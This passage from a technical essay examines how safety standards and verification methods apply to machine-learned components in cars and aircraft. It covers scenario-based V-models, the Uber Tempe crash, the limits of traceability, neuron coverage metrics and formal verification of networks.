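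The figure of 0.973 is hard to interpret. Multiplying the failure probabilities of 143 images gives this figure if each probability is 5% higher than the one before. But the calculated probability for a single image then passes 1 about halfway through the sequence, so the figure is better read as a cautious rule of thumb. Another limit, on images in which the network detects nothing, matches a calculation that treats failures in successive images as independent, which contradicts the assumption about runs.

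The position target has a simpler problem with units. Mean squared error is measured in square metres, so a value of 0.66 square metres corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 metres, which is more than the 0.66 metres that the requirement should protect.

Shahbeigi and colleagues leave several matters to later work, including what the confidence level means, how to choose contexts and what requirements the training data must meet. The lack of data requirements is the most serious omission, because the training data determine what the network learns. They also do not report training a network that meets the targets. The case study is good evidence that engineers can trace a hazard to a measurable target for a learned component, but much weaker evidence that they can justify the target's value.

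### A V-model built around scenarios

The National Academies' revision of the V-model begins with the data that the York group left for later. Work on the left arm starts with a catalogue of scenarios that together make up the system's operating conditions. Scenarios for a self-driving car might include turning right across a pedestrian crossing or merging onto an expressway. Each can specify the weather and whether parked vehicles, cyclists or pedestrians are present. The catalogue should also include deliberate attacks, such as stickers that fool a vision system.

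For each scenario and each learned component, designers then specify how much training data they need and how the examples must vary. They cannot know this at the outset, so they collect a trial set, train on growing portions of it, and plot accuracy against the amount of data. They can use the curve to estimate how many images a given accuracy would take, then decide whether to pay for more data or accept more errors and deal with them elsewhere in the design.

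The designers also specify two kinds of warning component. A novelty detector raises an alarm when an input is too unlike the training data for the network to handle reliably. Another detector checks whether the system is still within its intended conditions, for instance by looking for fog if the car may drive only in clear weather. Both need their own data, which is awkward for the novelty detector because engineers who collect examples of something new will usually want to train the main network on them.

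At the bottom of the V, where a programmer would write code, developers collect the data and train the components. Ordinary training minimises the average error, which tends to favour common cases over rare ones. The National Academies want developers to weight the errors so that the scenarios with the worst consequences get the lowest error rates. The component must also output an estimate of its uncertainty, and developers adjust these estimates until they are accurate. If the network gives a probability of 99% that a pedestrian is heading for one of three places, it should be right 99 times in 100.

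On the right arm of the V, testers measure the errors in each scenario separately, because a good average can hide a bad result in one of them. They also check whether the component relies on shortcuts. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence for a bear. Testers can change the backgrounds and see whether the answers change.

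This restores the pairing between the two arms of the V, since every scenario on the left has tests on the right. It also makes the catalogue of scenarios critical. The National Academies ask for an exhaustive catalogue, yet they describe roads as an open world in which cars will meet things that nobody has listed. They deal with this through an outer loop, in which engineers collect examples of anything new that a car meets, retrain the network and test again.

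The loop works only if the novelty detector detects what is new, and testers can try it only on novelties they have thought of. The National Academies acknowledge that nobody can check before deployment whether those novelties are representative of later ones. They suggest having several teams write the requirements independently and treating good agreement as a sign that the requirements are valid. This is a sensible check, but teams with similar experience may well overlook the same things, as happened with the separately written programs in the experiment by Brilliant and colleagues. The National Academies conclude that current machine-learned components fall short of safety-critical standards.

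### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crossing. The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, had been travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h). The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the system recorded.

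| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
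| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The system detected her early enough but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber's software predicted an object's path partly from a goal that depended on the object's class. It assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane, but gave pedestrians no goal unless they were near a crossing. According to the NTSB, the software could still have used someone's measured movement to predict that they would cross elsewhere, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

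Each time the object's class changed, the software also discarded its earlier positions. It therefore repeatedly treated the woman as a new, stationary object, although she was walking steadily towards the car's lane.

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second, because a false alarm could cause a violent and unnecessary manoeuvre. After that second, it would brake hard only if braking could still prevent the collision, and by then it could not. The system sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, which occurred at 39 mph.

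The requirements were only one of several factors. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It listed contributing factors that included Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks and its poor oversight of operators. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid radar interference.

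Still, people at Uber knew about the hazard that the software did not provide for. The company's test cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they occasionally encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and their training had covered jaywalking.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to predict that a pedestrian could cross anywhere and to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. It also removed the one-second delay. Uber then simulated the crash with a September 2018 version of the software. The simulated system classified the woman correctly at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and braked in time to avoid her. Uber ran this simulation itself, and because the new version differed in several ways at once, the result does not show how much each change contributed.

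No requirement could have guaranteed that the software would recognise a woman with a bicycle in the dark. Engineers could still have required it to assume that people may cross the road anywhere, and to keep an object's past positions when its class changes. They could have written, reviewed and tested both of these short requirements by ordinary methods, without defining what a pedestrian looks like. The second would have been useful because the classification kept changing.

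## What happens to design review and traceability?

At the bottom of the V, a reviewer of the programmed brake can read the rule in the unit that decides whether to brake. Each condition in the rule traces back to a requirement and a hazard.

A reviewer of the learned pedestrian detector finds a short program that runs the network and a file of weights. The program multiplies the brightness values of an image by weights, adds up the products, passes each sum through a simple function, and repeats this for every layer. Engineers should still review the program, since a mistake in the arithmetic could spoil every output. But the review reveals little about the detector's behavior, which depends on the weights. In *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues consider the weights at least as important as the code and note that people cannot directly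 understand them.

### Tracing a requirement to the weights

Suppose one requirement is that the detector must find children 13 metres ahead. Engineers can link this requirement to the hazard it addresses, the pictures of children in the training data, the finished network, and a test on other pictures of children, but not to particular weights, because nearly every weight is used in the calculation for every image. If the training algorithm raises one weight to reduce the error on a picture of a child, the change also affects the output for cyclists, lamp posts and empty roads.

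Splitting the requirement into smaller ones does not improve traceability. A team with separate targets for 360 combinations of distance, weather, light and type of person would record 360 links, all to the same file.

Tracing backwards from weights to requirements fails too. A network may have learned to react to something that no requirement mentions, such as the shadow of a bridge. A reviewer cannot find the weights responsible by looking for weights that trace to no requirement, because no individual weight traces to one.

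A modern network may have hundreds of millions of weights (Borg, Englund and colleagues, *Safely Entering the Deep*, 2018). A reviewer who read one weight per second without a break would need more than three years to read the first hundred million, and even then could not tell whether any of them was right.

### Aviation's Statement of Concerns

DO-178C expects developers to refine high-level requirements into low-level ones, from which a programmer can write the code directly. In 2019 the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, its European counterpart in aviation, set up a joint committee to work out how machine learning could fit into such a process. Its members came from industry, aviation authorities and universities.

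The committee began with the existing standards. Its Statement of Concerns was published in April 2021 as both SAE International's *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* and EUROCAE's *ER-022*. Warwick reported in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* that the committee concluded the existing standards were not adequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems and that the industry would need new ways to show compliance.

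SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US aviation regulator, summarizes the committee's reasons. In conventional engineering, people design software so that others can explain and audit it, and they can trace the source code to functional requirements. A machine-learning model's design is too complex for people to understand directly. A machine also produces the low-level design, which nobody can trace directly to what the system has to do.

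Some of the older objectives still apply. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) goes through the DO-178C objectives for level C software one by one, for a system that uses machine learning to classify runway signs. Its developers could show by peer review that the written requirements for the system, its components and its data were verifiable. They could also use traditional methods to analyse how data and control pass between the parts of the software. They found no counterpart for some other objectives in the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) guidance on machine learning, and flagged this as a possible gap.

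*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) places the break where the committee does. The training process and the weights replace source code, and the requirements document specifies neither. The paper also argues that traceability under DO-178C assumes the same input always gives the same output, and that a trained network violates this assumption. That is wrong for a component with fixed weights. A car's detector will draw the same boxes whenever it receives the same image, apart from small rounding differences on some computers. A tester can repeat the test, but has no design from which to predict the result for a different image.

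The Statement of Concerns represents the judgement of experienced people rather than measurement, and there was little in-service experience to compare it with. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) reported that commercial aircraft did not yet contain AI components.

### The audit of ISO 26262

Part 6 of the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 specifies 75 software development techniques, of which 34 apply to individual units and the rest to the architecture that connects them. Salay and colleagues assumed that developers would use machine learning only inside units, and sorted the 34 unit-level techniques into three groups.

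Some techniques can be used directly, mostly ones that treat the unit as a closed box. A tester can try values at the edges of the permitted range, or guess where errors are likely, without knowing whether a person wrote the unit. Fault injection, in which testers damage a component on purpose to see how the system responds, also works, because testers can break connections in a network or change its weights at random.

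Other techniques can be used if they are adapted. In a walk-through, for example, a programmer leads colleagues through the code step by step. They cannot do this with a file of weights unless someone first makes the network easier to understand.

About 40% of the 34 techniques (13 or 14) are inapplicable. For example, ISO 26262 discourages programmers from using one variable name for several purposes, and a network has nothing that corresponds to a variable name. The other 20 or so can be used as they stand or adapted. Those usable as they stand include many that the standard highly recommends, but mostly at the lower ASILs, where failures pose less risk.

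In a longer follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) went through the requirements of Part 6 again and showed where the losses occur.

| Unit-level techniques | Number | Use for a learned component |
|---|---|---|
| Notations for describing the design | 4 | Developers already use all of them |
| Design principles for code, such as avoiding recursion | 10 | Poor fit, because the principles assume a programming language |
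| Checks of the design and code, such as inspection | 8 | Walk-through and inspection need a model that people can interpret; some of the others need new tools |
| Kinds of unit test | 5 | Mostly usable, some after adaptation |
| Ways of deriving test cases | 4 | Usable as far as a partial specification reaches |
| Measures of structural coverage | 3 | Need substitutes for most kinds of model |

The 40% figure gives every technique the same weight, so a rule about variable names counts as much as a full inspection. It therefore doesn't measure the share of safety that a developer loses. Some of the inapplicable rules also aren't needed, because a typical image-recognition network has no pointers or unconditional jumps and so can't contain the mistakes that programmers make with them.

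The figure is too favourable in other respects. "Adaptable" means only that the researchers thought an adaptation was possible, not that anyone had carried it out or that the adapted technique would find as many faults as the original. The walk-through counts as adaptable, although making a network understandable enough for one is itself a research problem.

Salay and Czarnecki's follow-up also includes a weighted score. They gave each recommended technique one point and each highly recommended technique two, calculated the share of points belonging to techniques that remained usable, and averaged that share over the four ASILs. If two highly recommended techniques remain usable and one recommended technique does not, the share is four fifths, or 0.8. They scored verification, in which people or tools examine the design and code, separately from testing.

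With a full specification but a model that people cannot interpret, the score was 0.97 for testing and 0.26 for verification. With an interpretable model but no specification, it was 0.52 for testing and 0.50 for verification. The first pair of scores fits a component like the network that reproduces a table of stopping distances, which has a specification but no readable design. The pedestrian detector has neither, and Salay and Czarnecki give no score for that combination. Its scores could hardly be higher than 0.52 for testing and 0.26 for verification, which would leave about half of the testing techniques and a quarter of the verification techniques.

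### Requirements by intent

Salay and colleagues propose that ISO 26262 should specify techniques by their intent and maturity instead of their details. For example, the rule about variable names exists to prevent confusion that might hide a bug, so the standard could call for "accepted clarity increasing" techniques and let developers choose ones that suit their kind of software. This would also help developers who use languages unlike C, which Salay and colleagues think the standard unduly favours.

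The proposal would remove the rules that make no sense for a network but would not replace them. An assessor can accept a technique for increasing clarity only if the profession has one. Salay and Czarnecki acknowledged in 2018 that machine learning lacked generally accepted design principles of this kind. As an interim requirement, they suggested that developers choose the most interpretable type of model that can do the job and justify any less interpretable choice in the safety case.

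This argument is somewhat persuasive when a simple model performs nearly as well as a network. A developer whose system recognises pedestrians in camera images would probably reply that simpler models miss too many people. The assessor would then have a written justification for using a network but would still have no design to review.

### Questions from the Swedish car industry

Borg and colleagues encountered the same difficulties in a series of six workshops with Swedish companies, including Volvo's car and truck makers. The participants wanted to use networks to interpret camera images and could not tell how ISO 26262 applied to them. Four questions remained open:

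- whether a network is a single software unit or a larger component;
- whether a wrong classification could count as a hardware failure, so that the standard's numerical targets for hardware would apply;
- what complete test coverage means for a network, and how much is enough;
- which measures of accuracy belong in the requirements and in the later checks.

Salay and Czarnecki point out that ISO 26262 tolerates a very low rate of random hardware failures, since nobody can eliminate them, but treats every failed software test as a serious matter. A pedestrian detector will almost certainly fail some of its tests, so it is tempting to treat its wrong classifications as hardware failures, which would make some of them permissible.

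But the comparison does not hold for redundancy, where hardware engineers rely on it most. A second hardware part protects against random failures, but two copies of the same network will both miss the same child in the same picture. The numerical target might be reasonable for a detector, but the usual calculation of whether a design meets it would make the design look much safer than it is.

Workshop participants considered verifiable low-level requirements one of the greatest challenges. They also complained that existing engineering tools depended on readable source code, so companies had to add too many immature tools of their own.

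A survey by the same group suggests that these worries were common outside Sweden. Of 49 practitioners who answered in the summer of 2017, 29 agreed that their organisations found it particularly difficult to verify and validate features based on machine learning. Only 10 thought their organisations were well prepared to do so. The researchers recruited respondents through their own contacts and LinkedIn groups, and none claimed to be an expert in machine learning, so the figures give a rough picture of opinion at the time.

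### End-to-end driving

The audit assumed an architecture that people had designed, with a network confined to one unit. But some developers use a single network for the whole driving task. Salay and colleagues cite a system by Bojarski and colleagues, who trained a network to turn raw sensor data into steering commands without separate components for finding the lane or planning a path.

An end-to-end version of the emergency brake would take in camera images and output a brake command, without boxes around pedestrians, a calculated time to collision or the limit of 1.2 seconds. Reviewers could no longer read the decision rule to check it, nor could testers run it on its own with a distance of 13 metres and a speed of 10 metres per second. After a crash, investigators would have the images and the command. In the Tempe case, by contrast, one part of the software passed its classifications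 to another, so investigators could find out that the system had kept reclassifying the woman.

Salay and colleagues conclude that the unit level no longer exists in an end-to-end network. The network has layers, but they are general-purpose. Even a group of weights that seemed to detect lanes would not count as a unit, because retraining on slightly different data might rearrange it. Salay and colleagues add that an end-to-end network sometimes needs exponentially more training data than a system with a programmed architecture. They recommend that ISO 26262 not encourage the end-to-end approach and that it allow machine learning only at the component level.

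A system that is modular in name can have the same problem. If one enormous network does nearly all the work and a few programmed units surround it, reviewers can read very little of the design, even though the architecture diagram shows several components. ISO 26262 limits the size of components to prevent this, but the limit is hard to apply to a network because it is hard to judge how complex the network's task has become.

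Developers and researchers pursued end-to-end driving anyway. *Argus* (2025) attributes substantial investment in it to its ability to handle varied situations without detailed maps or large sets of handwritten rules. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review of the field, most papers report better benchmark scores or features such as training penalties for collisions, and the public evidence for safety is still mostly benchmark performance rather than safety certificates that would support deployment. The review adds that these systems can be safer than earlier networks that controlled the car directly. Companies may have stronger arguments in private safety cases, but outsiders cannot assess them.

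A benchmark score is a poor substitute for the missing traceability links in the V-model. If an engineer finds that a car brakes too late for children, she cannot use the score to trace the problem to a requirement or a part of the design.

One response is to surround the network with other software. *Argus* adds a component that watches for hazards while the car is driving and takes over from the network when it finds one. The safety argument then depends partly on that component, which engineers can specify separately.

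Another response is to restore some of the structure. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes an architecture that combines separate modules with end-to-end learning and can still be interpreted and debugged. If such a system outputs the positions of pedestrians on the way to a driving decision, testers can again check those positions against a requirement. This check is less useful if the modules also exchange other learned signals, because the path planner could rely on those instead. The system could then report a pedestrian correctly and still drive on.

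The same paper also predicts that assuring fully autonomous driving one module at a time will lead to circular reasoning. One possible reason is that whether a detector is good enough depends on how the planner uses its output, and whether the planner is good enough depends on what the detector misses.

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), by researchers at the University of Warwick, keeps the safety case but divides it differently. It applies the safety case to the development of an end-to-end system using 5M1E, a scheme from manufacturing quality control whose name usually stands for manpower, machines, materials, methods, measurement and environment. Engineers use the scheme to break broad safety claims into smaller ones, attach evidence to each, and record "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false. They can then trace every claim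 to its evidence. For driving decisions, though, that evidence is about how people developed the network and how it performed, because the network has no units to which engineers could trace the claims.

Recent advice remains close to Salay's. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) recommends modular or hybrid systems where the law requires full traceability of decisions or where a system needs formal certification at levels such as ASIL C or D. It allows for end-to-end systems where data are plentiful and the surroundings unstructured. City streets can meet both descriptions, and in that case the advice does not settle which architecture developers should use.

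### Can explanations replace a design review?

Interpretability methods are meant to make a trained model understandable to people. If they worked well enough, reviewers could do a walk-through of a network. Salay and Czarnecki point out that this would be useful even without a specification, because everyone is an expert on what a pedestrian looks like and could recognise bad logic.

Some methods describe a whole model, for example by extracting a set of rules or a decision tree (a chart of yes-or-no questions) that behaves approximately like the network. Reviewers can read the tree, but because the car runs the network, they would also need evidence that the two agree in the cases that matter. A small tree is unlikely to capture everything a large network does with an image.

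Other methods explain one output at a time. For instance, Bojarski and colleagues developed a tool that highlights the parts of an image their driving network used to choose a steering angle. A similar tool might show that the pedestrian detector had found a man by his legs. The team would then have reason to suspect, before any winter test, that the detector would have trouble with long coats.

Salay and Czarnecki would make this kind of check compulsory. They want developers to analyse why each test passed or failed, because a network can give the right answer for a bad reason. They also warn that some explanation methods generate a plausible, human-like justification without describing what the network did. A safety case can use only explanations that reflect how the model produced its output.

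Even a faithful explanation of one image does much less than a design review. A reviewer who reads the programmed rule learns what it will do at every distance and speed, including untested ones, while a highlighted picture gives information only about that picture. A thousand such pictures make the test results more informative and may reveal a shortcut, but the reviewer still has to guess about the next one.

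Recent work on aircraft and cars shows little sign that explanations have closed the gap. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE were still citing the lack of a directly understandable design as a reason for a new standard. *Argus*, from the same year, lists the lack of explicit, explainable logic as a weakness of end-to-end driving. Neither source is an experiment on interpretability. A convincing experiment would give reviewers networks with known defects and compare how many they found with the help of explanations with how many they found by testing alone.

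### Analysing how training can go wrong

Engineers can also review the process that produces the weights. ISO 26262 already requires methods such as failure mode and effects analysis, in which a team works out how each part of a design could fail and what the consequences would be. Salay and colleagues note that machine learning brings new kinds of fault, in the layout of the network, the learning algorithm and the training data. These faults can only make the component give a wrong output for some input, which is a familiar kind of failure, so the analysis of what a wrong output does to the car can stay as it is.

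An analysis of the pedestrian detector's training might include entries like these:

| Step | Possible fault | Effect on the detector | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Annotators leave out children in pushchairs | It learns to treat them as background | A second person labels a sample of the images |
| Image preparation | A program shrinks the images too much | Distant children become a few blurred pixels | Measure the smallest labelled person after shrinking |
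| Dividing the data | Almost identical images end up in both training and test sets | Test results look better than they should | Keep all images from one drive in the same set |
| Installation | The vehicle's camera sits higher than the one that took the training images | It sees people from an unfamiliar angle | Compare camera positions and test in the vehicle |

The last fault is similar to a problem raised in the Swedish workshops, where participants asked how far a truck maker could reuse images taken from a car. Salay and Czarnecki list a similar fault, a camera that points in a different direction during training than in use. They also propose that engineers check whether the training algorithm penalises dangerous errors enough and whether the network has memorised its training examples.

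This restores part of the lost review, because people write the labelling instructions, the program that prepares the images and the formula for the training error, and other people can read them and object. The team can also trace each check in the table to the hazard of missing a pedestrian.

The analysis is weaker at predicting the effects of a fault. In the programmed brake, an engineer who finds 2.1 typed in place of 1.2 can calculate how much too early the car will brake. But if 1% of the labels are wrong, the engineer cannot calculate which pedestrians the detector will miss, and has to correct the labels, retrain the detector and compare the results. Even a faultless training process can produce a network that misses people. Salay and Czarnecki propose the analysis but do not measure how many faults it would catch.

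Traceability works best with careful records. A NASA-sponsored book that Taylor edited in 2006, summarised by Borg and colleagues, already called for developers to track training data, network architecture and learning algorithms along with everything else that defines a system. Gariel and colleagues likewise want developers to link requirements, data, software, the training process and test results. With these records, a supplier that finds faulty labels in a batch of 5,000 images can look up which detectors trained on that batch and which cars carry them. If a car fails to detect a child, the records will list every image the detector learned from, but they will not identify which ones led to the mistake.

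## Can coverage or proof show that a network was tested enough?

A structural coverage tool shows testers which parts of the programmed brake's code their tests have not run. They can use the same tool on the pedestrian detector, but it will probably report 100% coverage after a test with a single photograph.

### Full coverage from one input

A network small enough to check by hand shows why. It looks at two neighbouring pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and should report an edge when they differ by 0.5 or more. Its program has three lines:

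- first = the larger of 0 and (left − right)
- second = the larger of 0 and (right − left)
- score = first + second

A score of at least 0.5 counts as an edge. "First" and "second" are the outputs of the network's two neurons, or units. Each is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative sum with zero. A unit is called active when its sum is positive.

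Suppose training has left one weight wrong, so that the second line calculates 0.6 × right − left. A tester tries a bright left pixel (0.9) and a dark right one (0.1). The units output 0.8 and 0, the score is 0.8, and the network correctly reports an edge. All three lines have run, so statement coverage is 100%. The program has no "if" statement, so branch coverage and modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) require nothing more. But if the tester swaps the two pixels, the score is only 0.44 and the network misses the edge.

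The pedestrian detector's program is larger, but it also runs the same lines whatever the image shows. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that one randomly chosen input executed all the code in most of the systems they tested.

### Counting neurons instead of lines

Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as a replacement, which is the share of a network's neurons whose output rises above a chosen threshold in at least one test. With a threshold of zero, the first test of the edge detector covers one of its two neurons, or 50%. In the *DeepXplore* experiments, single inputs executed all the code but covered less than 10% of the neurons.

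The researchers also wrote a program that alters an input both to activate more neurons and to make several networks trained for the same task disagree. The disagreement makes up for the lack of a full specification. If one driving network steers left and the others steer right, at least one of them is probably wrong, and nobody has to label the image. On 15 networks with 132,057 neurons in total, the program found thousands of errors. One driving network correctly turned left in one image but turned right, into a guardrail, in a slightly darker version.

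These inputs achieved 34.4% higher neuron coverage on average than the same number of random ones. The program was also searching directly for disagreements between the networks, so this result does not show that higher coverage helped find the errors. The method also misses any error that all the networks share, a familiar weakness of comparing separately written programs.

A few tests can be enough to reach maximum neuron coverage. According to *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018), Sun and colleagues used 25 random images of handwritten digits to cover close to 100% of the neurons in a network that reads such digits, but missed several kinds of incorrect behaviour. The edge detector needs only two tests to cover both its neurons. The second test, with a black left pixel and a white right one, activates the second neuron and gives a score of 0.6, which is a correct result. The two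 tests together still don't detect the wrong weight.

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) compares neuron coverage to statement coverage, the weakest of the ordinary code coverage measures. Researchers have since proposed stricter measures than neuron coverage. One, described in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), divides the range of outputs each neuron produced on the training data into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Another counts outputs that fall outside that range, on the theory that errors are more likely there.

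Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Their closest equivalent, sign-sign coverage, treats a neuron in one layer as a condition and a neuron in the next layer as a decision. To cover a pair, testers need two inputs such that changing from one to the other switches both neurons on or off (a change of sign) but switches no other neuron in the condition neuron's layer. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains that later layers combine simple features into complex ones, so tests should show how the simple features affect the complex ones. Two neighbouring layers of 50 neurons each contain 2,500 such pairs. Three related criteria consider changes in a neuron's value as well as its sign.

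The resemblance to MC/DC is loose because nothing holds the other conditions fixed. The other neurons in the layer may stay active while their values change greatly, and those changes could have switched the decision neuron.

A gap in coverage is also harder to interpret in a neural network. Engineers can compare an untested branch of the brake's code with the requirements. But they have no requirement for a neuron in the detector that no test activates, and they usually don't know what the neuron responds to.

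### Does higher coverage find more faults?

In *Is neuron coverage a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues took existing programs that search for inputs a network gets wrong and added a reward for activating more neurons. Because of the higher coverage, the resulting test sets exposed fewer defects, their inputs looked less natural, and the network's answers were spread less evenly across the possible classes. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022), which introduces another testing method, refers to doubts that raising neuron coverage is a meaningful goal when generating tests.

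*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a network's test coverage has only a limited correlation with its robustness. A network is robust in this sense if small changes to an input do not change its answer. Raising coverage therefore does not necessarily make a network more robust.

Researchers kept looking for better measures after these results. The 2025 survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* cites criteria based on how surprising an input is compared with the training data, and on cause and effect between neurons. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues introduced Neural Coverage (NLC), which measures how widely neuron outputs in each layer vary and how they vary together. In their experiments, NLC outperformed older criteria.

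Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that NLC lacks properties that any coverage measure needs, such as never decreasing when tests are added. For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of its outputs. Two tests with outputs of +10 and −10 give an NLC of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

Yuan and colleagues dealt with this by ignoring any test that would lower the value, which makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If the tests with outputs of +5 and −5 come first, all four count and the value is 62.5. If they come last, they are ignored and the value stays at 100. In experiments on real networks, Kim and colleagues found that changing the order could reduce NLC by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a team cannot use it to decide when to stop testing.

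Kim and colleagues also question the evidence that NLC works better. Yuan and colleagues assumed that a more diverse set of tests must have higher coverage, and judged each criterion by whether it ranked more diverse sets higher. This shows whether a criterion measures diversity, but not whether tests that score well on it find more faults.

Input domain coverage is a promising measure based on the test images rather than the tested network's neurons. It uses a second network to describe images by a small number of features, then measures how many combinations of those features the tests include. Kim and colleagues report that it correlates strongly with fault detection. It resembles the proposals to check how well test images cover children, wheelchair users, dusk and rain, except that a program chooses the features instead of a person.

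Neuron-based measures may still help a program search for difficult images, and Kim and colleagues accept that use for NLC. But these measures are much weaker as evidence in a safety case. Even if tests covered 99% of a detector's neurons, an assessor would have little reason to believe that the detector would find a child at dusk.

### Proving a property for a whole region

In formal verification, a program called a verifier tries to prove mathematically that a network satisfies a property for every input in a region, rather than running the network on selected inputs. If the property is false, the verifier can produce a counterexample, an input that violates it.

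For the edge detector, engineers might require a score of at least 0.5 whenever the left pixel is between 0 and 0.2 and the right pixel is between 0.8 and 1. This region contains infinitely many pairs of brightness values, so nobody could test them all. A verifier can check it in three steps:

1. It works out the range of each unit. The value of left − right is at most −0.6, so the first unit is inactive throughout the region. The faulty second unit's sum, 0.6 × right − left, lies between 0.28 and 0.6, so that unit is always active.
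2. It replaces the network with a simpler formula. With the first unit at zero and the second active, the score equals 0.6 × right − left.
3. It looks for the lowest score. With a left pixel of 0.2 and a right pixel of 0.8, the score is 0.28, which violates the requirement.

If the weight were correct, the score would equal right − left and its lowest value would be 0.6. The verifier would then have proved the property for the whole region.

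Larger regions are harder to verify. If both pixels can have any brightness from 0 to 1, each unit is active for some inputs and inactive for others, so the verifier has to split the problem into cases. It assumes that the first unit is active, then that it is inactive, and within each case it does the same for the second unit.

This gives four cases. In each one the network is again a linear formula, which the simplex method, a standard technique for linear problems, can handle. Some cases are impossible. In the faulty edge detector, the two units cannot both be active, because the left pixel would have to be brighter than the right one and also less than 0.6 times as bright.

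Each additional unit doubles the number of cases. Ten units give 1,024, and 300 units give 2<sup>300</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast in the worst case. A practical verifier has to avoid examining most of the cases.

### The aircraft networks

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft, the intruder, is nearby, ACAS Xu advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict. Developers had specified the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft computers. They trained 45 networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five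 inputs: the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds.

Reluplex treats a ReLU's input and output as separate variables and temporarily allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU function. It then corrects these violations one by one, and splits a unit into two cases only after correcting it five times. It also keeps narrowing the range of values each unit can take. The researchers often found that after Reluplex had split about 10% of the units, the narrower ranges determined whether each remaining unit was active or inactive.

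They checked ten properties, including these:

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit (low scores are better) | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time on 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all |
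| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | 1 | Proved |
| If the vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | Out of time |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was a weak left turn, the network repeats it or reports "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample |

Proving the first property took about 110 hours of computing in total. The counterexample to the last property was an input for which the network's output contradicted the table. It confirmed a discrepancy that had already appeared in simulations, and the researchers said retraining would address it.

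Engineers could write these properties down because the table already specified the right advice and the inputs were quantities such as distance and speed. "Directly ahead," for example, translates into a range of angles. When a network's advice differed from the table's, the engineers knew that the network had to change.

A verifier cannot decide whether a property is a sensible requirement, so they still had to do that validation themselves. They decided that the 35 networks that violated the second property were behaving acceptably. The networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advice, so "clear of conflict" can score badly after a different instruction even when the intruder is far away.

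Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic for speed, so its proofs can be wrong. Katz and colleagues added checks on the rounding error but acknowledged that these did not guarantee a correct result. Even a correct proof about the network's advice does not show that an aircraft following it will avoid a collision, because that also depends on how both aircraft move. The researchers suggested combining their method with other work on that problem.

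### What verifiers could do in 2026

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools on 24 regular sets of problems and six additional sets. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. Eleven teams took part in 2026, up from eight in 2025, as reported by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

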